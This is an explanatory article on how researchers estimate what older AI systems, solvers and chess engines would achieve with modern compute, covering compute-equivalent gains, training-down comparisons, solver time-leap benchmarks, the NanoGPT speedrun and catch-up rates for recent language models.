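# Scaling up older AI systems to estimate counterfactual progress: methods and reliability

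## What it means to scale up an old system

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4, a far more capable one, in 2023. OpenAI used much more computing power to train GPT-4 and could draw on four more years of research into how to train such models. How much of the difference between the two models would remain if OpenAI had had GPT-4's computing power for training GPT-2 in 2019?

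Researchers who measure AI progress ask how well an older system would perform if it were scaled up, because the answer helps separate the effect of more computing power from the effect of better methods. They can almost never settle the question by experiment. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the computing for GPT-4's training cost around $50 million, and nobody has much reason to spend that on a design from 2019. Researchers instead infer the answer from small retraining runs, extrapolated curves, or statistics on released models, or they run the reverse test and measure how little compute new methods need to match old results.

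### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trains on. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

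Loss is a model's average error when it predicts text that it did not see in training. Lower is better. It never reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text, and the part that no amount of compute should remove is the irreducible loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula for loss as a function of compute, model size or data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a well-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

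L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grows. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text, and one split between model size and data minimises the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers call a model with the loss-minimising split "Chinchilla-optimal", after the model in that work. Earlier guidance, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, favoured model size much more. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would scale both by about the same factor, a little over three.

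The recipe is everything else that determines how a model trains: the network's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, the settings and, where stated, the data. The reference system is the older recipe in a comparison.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A better recipe gives lower loss for the same compute, but a difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself. Davidson and colleagues convert it into compute. They were studying techniques that improve a model after its main training run, though the procedure works for any change of recipe:

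1. Measure the performance of a model without the improvement, at training compute C.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the improvement, also at C.
3. Estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the improvement would match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose the old recipe follows the formula above exactly. With 10²¹ FLOP, split optimally, it reaches a loss of about 2.33. A new recipe reaches 2.21 with the same compute. To close even this small gap of 0.12 with compute alone, the old recipe would need 4 × 10²¹ FLOP according to the formula, so the compute-equivalent gain is 4×. The new model's effective compute, meaning its training compute multiplied by the gain, is 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

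A figure like 4× is incomplete without the reference system because, as Davidson and colleagues note, the relation between compute and ability differs between model families. The figure also depends on the benchmark. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that a "level of performance" may change with the benchmark, and a recipe that saves a lot of compute on one test may save little on another.

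*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts GPT-4's effective compute at roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000 times GPT-2's. It also estimates that the raw compute in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5× a year, while the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 3 a year. Over four years, those rates compound to about 410× more raw compute and a gain in efficiency of about 81×. As a first estimate based on these trends, scaling up GPT-2 with four more years of compute growth would have provided the increase in raw compute but not the gain in efficiency.

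That number is shaky. The product of the two factors is about 33,000, well short of the stated range, so at least one of them must have grown faster than its trend between these two models. The annual rate for better methods is also very uncertain. A post in Gradient Updates, the newsletter of the AI trends research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess of about 10× a year for recent progress, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. Compounded over four years, that range becomes 16× to about 6 million×. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also cautions that its figures describe the effect of slightly more compute or slightly better algorithms, and that one cannot simply extrapolate what either would do alone over many orders of magnitude. This caution applies directly to the GPT-2 case.

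### More compute, and nothing cleverer

Scaling up GPT-2 also requires specifying what its developers may do with the extra compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) encountered this issue at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. To estimate the growth in effective compute from 2012 to 2018, they multiplied the 25-fold efficiency gain over that period by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs. The result was 7.5 million, but it is unclear exactly what that number multiplies.

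Their answer was to imagine researchers "scaling up" the training of 2012 models until they reached the abilities of 2018 models, and to ask how much more efficient the 2018 methods were than this scaled-up training. Scaling up includes more compute, the extra parameters that come with it, enough extra data to avoid overfitting (learning the training examples by rote) and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

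Hernandez and Brown first considered what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but set this idea aside because nobody can observe it. They thought one could approximate it by having clever physicists and mathematicians who did not know modern machine learning work on the same problems without access to its results, but that this would be very expensive. I suspect most people think of something like the elite team when they first hear the question, but that team would have had ideas of its own, which the definition they adopted instead rules out.

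Some narrower versions of the question are easier to answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* considers what AlexNet's makers could have done with a much larger budget in 2012 by asking how large a training run anyone could have orchestrated on that year's graphics cards. An answer would tell us how much compute the team could have used, but not how good the resulting model would have been.

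### Three different counterfactuals

Much of the confusion in this area comes from people using the same words for three different imagined histories.

Scaling up an old system can mean keeping its recipe frozen and adding only compute. The architecture, settings and data stay the same, which tests how much one particular procedure gains from a larger budget. GPT-2 would probably not gain very much, because it has too little training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that closely matches GPT-2's training text, at about 9 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs about 210 billion tokens, or some 23 passes through the same text.

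The run might also break down. Patel and Han argue that newer recipes mainly helped by making large amounts of compute usable at all, because as models and clusters grow, the training signal can explode or vanish, and memory and bandwidth can run out. If a frozen recipe fails for such reasons, the failure tells us something about its engineering limits. But it is an unfair measure of how much later ideas contributed, because the old system's makers would have noticed these faults and tried to fix them.

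Scaling up an old system can mean keeping its recipe but adapting the data and tuning to the new scale. Hernandez and Brown use this version, which measures what a compute-equivalent gain is meant to measure, namely how much compute the newer ideas are worth. But the line between tuning and a new idea is not sharp. The shift from Kaplan's split to the Chinchilla-optimal one changes only how large to make the network and how long to train it, so one might call it tuning. It was also a published discovery that took the field two years. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a model with the older split needs 3.7 times the compute of a model with the newer one, assuming that developers really followed the 2020 guidance, which outsiders can't check for many models. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the same discovery was worth 8 to 16 months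 of the field's progress. By Gundlach and colleagues' figure, the old system's shortfall at that scale changes by a factor of nearly four depending on whether its hypothetical operators are allowed to find the better split themselves. I know of no principled place to draw this line, so an estimate is interpretable only if its makers say where they drew it.

**Giving the whole field more compute** means imagining that everyone in 2019 had the hardware of 2023 and that researchers were free to develop any new ideas it led to. The question becomes how much of the progress the extra compute would have caused, including through those ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers the reverse, whether algorithms would have improved more slowly without the build-out of data centres.

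There are decent reasons to think researchers with more compute would have found some improvements sooner. Some improvements give larger gains in larger training runs, so they are easy to miss or dismiss in small experiments. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The older LSTM (long short-term memory) design processes text one token after another. At the compute of 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat it so clearly that somebody would notice. The Chinchilla correction may be a real example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that it came late because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because exposing it took a series of massive runs. With GPT-4's compute in 2019, the field might have caught the error much sooner.

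If that is right, the field-wide counterfactual leaves a smaller difference between 2019 and 2023 than the adapted recipe does, because it counts the ideas that compute helped people find as effects of compute. The two results don't conflict, since they answer different questions. The adapted recipe is the one to use for estimating what a lab with an old method and a large cluster could build. Judging whether restricting compute would also slow research requires the field-wide version, for which the evidence is much thinner.

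### Scaling up and training down

Even with the counterfactual settled, researchers can make the comparison in two directions. Scaling up means estimating how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new system's result. Training down means finding how little compute the new recipe needs to match the old system's result. Training down is feasible in practice because it involves small runs, and it measures what researchers call catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a result that some system has already achieved.

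GPT-2 provides an example of training down. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a ratio of roughly 600. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of this cost reduction. The post's rough guess is 6× from hardware, 2.5× from better use of a given hardware set-up, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Without the hardware factor, the reduction is about 100×. The comparison doesn't show what GPT-2's recipe would need to match GPT-4.

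The two directions give the same ratio if the new recipe cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. In the 4× example, the new recipe would then reach the old loss of 2.33 with a quarter of the compute, 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On a graph of loss against the logarithm of compute, the new curve would be the old one shifted to the left. But the curves often aren't parallel. When Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 3.4 (after subtracting the irreducible part) and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Training a smaller Transformer to match an LSTM's loss of 3.4 would therefore have given a ratio of 7.9, while scaling up the LSTM to match a Transformer's loss of 2.5 would have given 29.

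If the old recipe's loss curve flattens above the new result, no amount of compute closes the gap and the scaling-up ratio does not exist. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how this affects measurements based on a single threshold. When the threshold is easy, growth in compute soon brings the early models within reach of it, so better algorithms look unimportant, whereas with a hard threshold they seem to account for nearly all the progress.

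Practical differences also make the ratios differ. In Hernandez and Brown's experiment, only AlexNet had been heavily tuned to reach AlexNet's level of accuracy, so the measured saving is too small. In the other direction, a developer who reproduces an old result with less compute today can increase the saving by using a stronger model as a teacher, which no one could do when the result was new. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the language model BERT, for about 3% of the original training compute. That saving is real for anyone catching up, but it is little help in estimating how much compute BERT's predecessors would have needed to match BERT.

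Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress in image classification, because it starts from AlexNet and so leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, to match the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. For a method as old as brute-force search, the ratio becomes astronomical. In such cases, they recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead of quoting a ratio.

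## Old programs and old network designs given modern computing power

Unlike a neural network, an ordinary program needs no training, so anyone with a working copy of an old program can run it on a new machine and directly observe how well it performs with modern computing power. The added compute is run-time compute, which the program uses while it searches for an answer.

The usual design runs an old program and a new program on both an old machine and a new one. The old program on the old machine gives the starting point, and the new program on the new machine gives present performance. Running the old program on the new machine shows what better hardware alone would have achieved. Running the new program on the old machine does the same for better methods.

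### Solvers for logical formulas

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, 2020) tested old and new SAT solvers on both an old and a new computer. These programs check whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The old computer had a Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one was a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

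| Solver | Formulas solved on the 1999 machine | Formulas solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of these three | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of these three | 124 | 198 |

If a formula counts as solved when at least one solver of a given generation solved it, new hardware alone raised the total from 87 to 124, and so did new software alone. Together they added 111 formulas, 50% more than the sum of the two separate gains, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. If the hardware upgrade is counted first, hardware gets credit for 37 formulas and software for 74. If software is counted first, the numbers are reversed.

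The old solvers also gained very different amounts from the new machine. Siege solved two and a half times as many formulas on it, while Grasp solved only three more. Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented methods from several periods in a uniform style. His version of the method that dominated in the early 1990s, which tries out values and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, solved 6 formulas on the old machine and 4 on the new one. His version of the method that replaced it, which also records why each attempt failed, went from 31 to 98. So the later method had been limited by compute, whereas the new machine did not help the earlier one. A search tree can double in size with each extra variable, in which case a machine 20 times as fast can handle only four or five more variables in the same time.

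Fichte and colleagues deliberately picked formulas that were not entirely out of reach for the old solvers, and had to edit some of the old source code before modern compilers would accept it. Both steps helped the old solvers. In one respect, though, the test was stricter than a real upgrade, because every solver could use only 512 MB of memory on either machine, so the old ones gained a faster processor but no extra memory.

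The new solvers were also at a disadvantage. Although MapleSat19 had won the 2019 competition, it solved fewer formulas than Glucose or CaDiCaL on the 1999 machine. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

### Solvers for optimisation problems

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison for solvers, which are programs that find optimal plans. In a linear problem, the solver looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of linear constraints. In a mixed-integer problem, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open, and the solver may have to search through a huge number of combinations.

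To measure the effect of hardware by itself, Koch and colleagues used a routine in the commercial solver CPLEX that had apparently not changed in two decades. The versions from 2000 and 2019 took the same number of steps and ran equally fast on the same machine. In their tests, the old version averaged 1,146 seconds on a Pentium III and 56 seconds on a modern desktop processor, a speed-up of about 20×. The gain roughly halved when other work kept the rest of the processor busy, so the hardware factor depends on the test conditions.

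On the modern machine, they then compared the fastest result for each problem from solvers of 2000 to 2003 with the fastest from solvers of 2017 to 2020. Better algorithms gave a speedup of about 9× on linear problems and 50× on mixed-integer ones. With the hardware factor, the total speedups were about 180× and 1,000×. They could not test the new software on the old machine, because modern 64-bit programs do not run on it.

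The gains varied widely around the averages. The combined gain from hardware and software was 33× on one mixed-integer problem and nearly 44,000× on another, where the time fell from more than a day to under three seconds. The 20× hardware gain also reflects only the part of the new machine that the old programs could use. Most of the old code uses a single processor core and cannot address more than 4 GB of memory, so the other seven cores and most of the 64 GB went unused. Using them would have required rewriting the programs.

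### Problems the old program never solves

The 50× figure covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems that both generations of solvers finished within 24 hours. In the most recent of the three test collections, the old solvers failed to solve 149 of 240 problems within 24 hours on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those problems.

Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that the old solvers took between 2 and 24 hours to solve, so twelve times as much computing time helped very little. However, the old solvers eventually finished nearly all the linear problems if they had enough memory.

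Nobody can measure a speed-up on a problem that the old solver never finishes, so any number used in its place depends on the experimenter's choices. When Koch and colleagues counted each failure as taking the full time limit, they got a speed-up of 37× with a one-hour limit and 335× with a 24-hour limit. When they counted each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit, they got 8,125×. They preferred to report the speed-up on problems that both generations solved and, separately, the share that only the new solvers could solve.

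Bixby handled timeouts differently in an older, much-cited benchmark, described in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). He ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 real-world mixed-integer problems, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) per run. When a version ran out of time, he entered 30,000 seconds as its solution time.

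Capping the recorded solving time makes the old versions look faster than they are. If an old version would need 3 million seconds, about five weeks, for a problem that a new version solves in 30 seconds, the true ratio is 100,000, but the benchmark records 1,000. Hernandez and Brown considered the results conservative for this reason, though they also pointed out that the benchmark's creator ran Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, and had an incentive to show large gains.

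Bixby compared each version with the next and multiplied the average gains to get a total of more than 29,000×. For each comparison he left out the problems that neither version solved, which also raised the result, because those problems would have counted as a gain of 1× and lowered the average. Each average therefore covers a different set of problems, and their product is not a speed-up on any fixed set. Koch and colleagues cite Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last of these versions, which found an average gain of only 67.9× on 1,734 problems. Lodi's count of solved problems is easier to interpret. Within 30,000 seconds, the 1991 version solved 15.0% of 1,852 problems and the 2007 version solved 67.1%.

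Gains in this field are still large and hard to measure precisely. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that mixed-integer solvers have become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s through better algorithms and hardware combined.

Bixby's history also makes it harder to say what counts as an old method. From the early 1970s to the late 1990s, commercial mixed-integer solvers used largely the same basic algorithms, and they became faster because their linear solvers and the computers running them improved. Meanwhile, researchers published decades of theory that hardly any commercial solver used. In 1998 the developers of CPLEX systematically added these ideas, and the new version was more than ten times as fast as the previous one on the same machine. The gain appears in the benchmark in 1998, but much of the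 knowledge behind it was already published, so a team with a large computer could have achieved some of it years earlier.

### Chess engines

Elo ratings measure the strength of chess players and programs on a finer scale than solved or unsolved. A side rated 200 points above its opponent should score about three-quarters of the available game points. Researchers can therefore increase one program's thinking time until it plays as well as another.

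In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a modern program and one of the strongest conventional chess engines, could examine, and estimated which year's hardware each limit corresponded to. With the computing power of a 1994 home computer, the engine still matched the rating of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer in 1997. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke used measured Stockfish speeds instead of general processor ratings, which changed the estimate from 1994 to 1997. Chess programs for home computers reached Kasparov's rating in about 2006, so better software was worth around ten years of hardware progress.

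Running a new chess engine on old hardware is the chess version of training down. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also asked for the reverse test, an old engine on modern hardware, and offered a prize for it. He expected the two tests to give different results because programmers write each engine for the computers of its day. For example, a new engine might beat the old one with 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new machine's compute to compete. The first comparison would show a 100-fold improvement at the task the old engine was designed for. The second would also include the new engine's adaptation to large computers.

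*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes Hippke's failed first attempt to scale up an old engine. He matched Rebel 6, from a line of engines that had been among the strongest since the 1980s, against a current Stockfish, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Without any wins or draws, he could tell that Rebel was much weaker but not by how much, so he could not calculate how much compute would make up the difference.

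He then compared engines that were closer together, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Good consumer processors became about eight times as fast over the same period, which supplied three of the five doublings the old engine needed. In rating points, the eightfold increase closed 50% of the gap on a public rating list, and 30% of the larger gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing versions against each other. These games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer ones would give similar results.

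The experiment provides a check on a common shortcut. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Stockfish's rating gains into efficiency gains with a fixed formula, which treats every 99 points or so as equivalent to a doubling of compute. For the same two engines, the formula gives about 14× from the rating gap in the public list and about 82× from the gap in the developers' own tests, while the direct measurement was 32×. The shortcut can therefore be off by a factor of two or more in either direction, even for two versions of one program eight years apart.

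The rating gained from each doubling of compute also shrinks as an engine gets more compute, so a fixed exchange rate between the two doesn't hold over a wide range. When Hippke halved Stockfish 8's compute from its full level, its rating fell by only 14 points. The last halving, down to about 4,000 positions per move, lowered it by 335. In curves that Hippke fitted to two engines, the gain from further compute approaches zero, so an old engine might need many times more compute to gain the last few points.

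*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds that each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 rating points for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. But programmers also improved their methods during those decades, so correlations of this kind overstate the effect of compute alone.

### Neural networks

Researchers who retrain an old kind of network at a large scale usually also improve its design, so their results are better evidence of whether a family of designs can scale than of how one historical system would have performed.

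Convolutional networks, the older design used by AlexNet in 2012, process an image by passing small filters across it. Around 2020 many researchers came to believe that vision transformers, which apply the Transformer design to patches of an image, made better use of very large datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested this belief by training a family of convolutional networks called NFNets on JFT-4B, a huge collection of labelled images. They increased the training compute from 400 to 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours, a factor of 275, and loss fell along a steady power law. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched the published accuracy of vision transformers trained with similar compute, and the best one classified 90.4% of images correctly.

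Convolutional networks had therefore lacked compute and data, at least for classifying images. But NFNets are a 2021 design, and Smith and colleagues compared them with reported results instead of training both designs side by side. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already shown that a modernised convolutional network could compete with leading vision transformers by combining many design choices that researchers had examined separately over the previous decade. Neither result implies that AlexNet itself would have matched vision transformers.

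A much older idea, the n-gram model, fared worse. It predicts the next word by looking up the last few words in a large body of text and counting what followed them. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built one on 5 trillion tokens, as much text as large neural models train on. They removed the traditional limit of a few words, so the model uses the longest matching passage it can find. The computing goes into building and searching an index that makes these lookups fast, instead of adjusting parameters.

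The model's top choice for the next token was right 47% of the time, which is high for pure lookup, and combining it with neural models improved their predictions. On its own, however, its loss is not useful for comparison. The model assigns zero probability to any continuation that never followed the matched passage in the collection, and a single such continuation in the test text makes the average loss infinite. Adding more text makes these cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because people keep writing new sentences. Smoothing the counts can avoid the zeros, but the result then depends on the smoothing method as well as the amount of text.

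Recurrent networks have had the most thorough modernisation. Gundlach and colleagues found that a conventional LSTM falls further behind the Transformer as compute grows. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024) redesigned the LSTM in *xLSTM*. They kept the basic idea of a memory that the network updates token by token, with gates that control what it stores and forgets. They changed the gates, enlarged the memory from single numbers to matrices, and borrowed techniques from modern language models. In one of xLSTM's two layer types, they also removed the connection that had forced the LSTM to process tokens in order during training, so modern chips can process many at once.

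*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) then measured how the new design scales by training models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens and comparing them with Transformers. In typical settings xLSTM scaled better than Transformers, and its advantage grew with the length of the text, because a Transformer compares each token with all earlier ones while xLSTM carries forward a memory of fixed size. The team included Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, so replication by people less attached to the design would be valuable.

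If the result holds up, models with a recurrent memory can perform competitively at these scales. But xLSTM's scaling curve doesn't show how the original LSTM would have scaled, because the changes that let the design use a modern cluster are recent ideas.

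## Training new systems to match old results

Researchers choose a result that an old system reached and record, year by year, the least training compute any newer method needs to match it.

### AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, which AlexNet reached when they trained it themselves. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. They trained later networks, mostly using public code with its suggested settings, and recorded how many epochs (passes through the training set) each one needed to match AlexNet. Each network's training compute is the number of operations per image times the number of labelled training images (about 1.28 million) times the number of epochs.

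The 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 means that the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown split the saving for each record-setting network into fewer epochs and cheaper epochs:

| Network | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from cheaper epochs | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
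| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

An epoch of GoogLeNet takes about 2.6 times as much compute as an epoch of AlexNet, but GoogLeNet needed only 8 epochs to match the result AlexNet reached in 90. The two ShuffleNets saved more by using less compute per epoch. EfficientNet-b0 needed just 4 epochs, according to figures its developers supplied.

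Newer networks did not always need less compute to match AlexNet. VGG-11 ends up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Some networks used extra compute partly because they were larger than this target required. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to suit the easier target, its compute fell by a factor of 2.1. That saving came from choosing a smaller network for a modest goal, so it is weak evidence of how much ResNet's ideas help at a larger scale.

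The 44× figure also depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. The network reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the last 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that they would have reported a 30× saving for the same later networks if the original run had ended at epoch 62. Their choice of learning-rate schedule, which controls how much a network adjusts at each stage of training, often changed the measured saving by another factor of two to four.

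The rate was steadier than one might expect from these problems. The compute needed to match ResNet-50's higher accuracy fell 10-fold in about four years, halving every 17 months. But other tasks gave very different rates. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer matched an older design, seq2seq, with 61 times less compute after three years. OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 system to the same skill with a fifth of the compute two months later. Part of that reduction came from retraining on a more stable game, since updates had kept changing the rules during the original ten months of training.

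### The gains that came before the first success

AlexNet's saving in the table is 1× because it is the baseline, so the test doesn't measure how much it improved on earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown suspected that first successes like AlexNet's account for more progress than the later savings do.

A test that starts with AlphaGo would miss the possible 1,000-fold gain in their example of scaling up the game-playing system DQN to match AlphaGo. It would record only later savings, such as the 8-fold reduction they estimated between AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero.

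OpenAI compared this pattern to the "tick-tock" cycle of chip development. A new ability (the tick) usually takes a lot of compute, and refined versions (the tock) then need less. Training down measures only the tock. The figure of 1,000× is an informed guess, since nobody scaled DQN up to check it, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. If a new method makes an infeasible result possible with a lot of compute, a test that starts from that high-compute version leaves out the method's contribution.

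One reader of the study proposed the reverse experiment: measuring how long each former record holder, including AlexNet, would have to be trained to match the best current system. The reader wondered whether they could match it without an astronomical amount of training.

Training AlexNet for longer looks very unlikely to match ResNet-50's accuracy. In Hernandez and Brown's run, the last 31% of the compute raised AlexNet's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, while ResNet-50 scores almost 14 points higher on the same test. A schedule designed for a longer run might add a little more, but is very unlikely to close that gap. To test the old design fairly, researchers would also have to enlarge the network and train it on more images, as Hernandez and Brown's definition of scaling up allows. They could start with several moderately larger AlexNets and see whether accuracy keeps rising or levels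 off below ResNet-50's.

### The race to match GPT-2

For language models, the same test has become a public contest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants race to train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100 graphics processors. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the contest back to code that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in early 2024, which took the equivalent of 45 minutes. The record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year.

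An analysis of the contest's records up to 2026 suggests that entrants saved time mostly by reducing training compute, the number of operations needed to train the model. Compute fell by a factor of roughly 30, while everything else, including faster code, contributed a speedup of only about 1.1×. These numbers are rough because the analyst had AI models estimate the operation counts from the records.

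The annual rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the period chosen. A 30-fold saving is about 1.6× a year over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026. But entrants made all these gains after early 2024, and over two years the same saving would be more than 5× a year. The lower rate makes sense if Karpathy's code represents the methods of 2019 and the entrants were mainly collecting ideas the field had found since. This is partly true, since rotary position embeddings, a way of representing each word's position, date from 2021. But many of the most recent improvements had not appeared anywhere outside the contest.

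The speedrun's rules fix the training data, so its results also leave out gains from better text. Karpathy's separate nanochat project includes those gains. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level has been falling by about 2.5× a year, which is about 600-fold over seven years. Part of that saving comes from cheaper hardware. The speedrun analyst estimates that the price of an operation fell roughly 10-fold from 2019 to 2024, more than the 6× guessed for hardware in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Removing a 10-fold fall in hardware prices leaves a saving of about 60×, or 1.8× a year.

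The contest's founder expects that some speedrun tricks will not carry over to larger networks. When contestants tried the improvements on a network with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the size of the contest's usual one, the gains were similar but slightly smaller. That is reassuring for models of GPT-2's size, but modern models are far larger.

### Catching up with recent models

In December 2025 an analyst applied the test to models released from 2023 to 2025 without training anything. The analyst combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The index then averaged ten tests. The method has four steps:

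1. Choose a score, such as 30.
2. Go through the models that reached it in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than all the earlier ones.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope gives the annual fall in the compute needed.
4. Repeat this for other scores and combine the slopes.

The median slope was equivalent to a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average with subjective weights for the different scores gave 57×, which the analyst rounded to 60×. By either figure, developers were catching up much faster than the 3× a year that earlier work had found for pre-training alone. But the individual rates varied enormously:

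| Index score | Models used for the line | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The analyst gave scores of 50 and above no weight in the average, because each of those lines runs through only two models released less than two months apart. The score of 45 did count. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute. The analyst acknowledged that nobody had discovered methods ten times better in that week. Dropping the score of 45 reduces the weighted average from 57× to about 25× but leaves the median at about 16×, so the median is the better summary.

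In the comments, a critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, which would make these models unusually easy to match with less compute. The analyst removed both and got an average of 44×, again with a median of 16×. The critic accepted that their claim was wrong but still considered the method unreliable. With only the most confident compute estimates, for example, the rates ranged from 1.2× to 19,400× a year. The analyst agreed that the exact number was uncertain but replied that even the lower results were generally above 3×.

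Errors in the compute estimates also push the rate up. Underestimating a model's compute can make it wrongly appear to have reached a score with the least compute, which steepens the line. An overestimate usually has no effect, because the method ignores high-compute models unless they were the first to reach the score. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few database entries that the analyst later judged to be wrong.

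The critic also questioned the scores, because developers of later models are more likely to have trained them for these particular tests, and test questions leak into training text over time. The analyst agreed that both were important limitations. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a more recent model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gained 10 points on the index between its April and July versions, even though the two have identical architectures. We cannot tell from the score alone how much of such a gain would carry over to other work.

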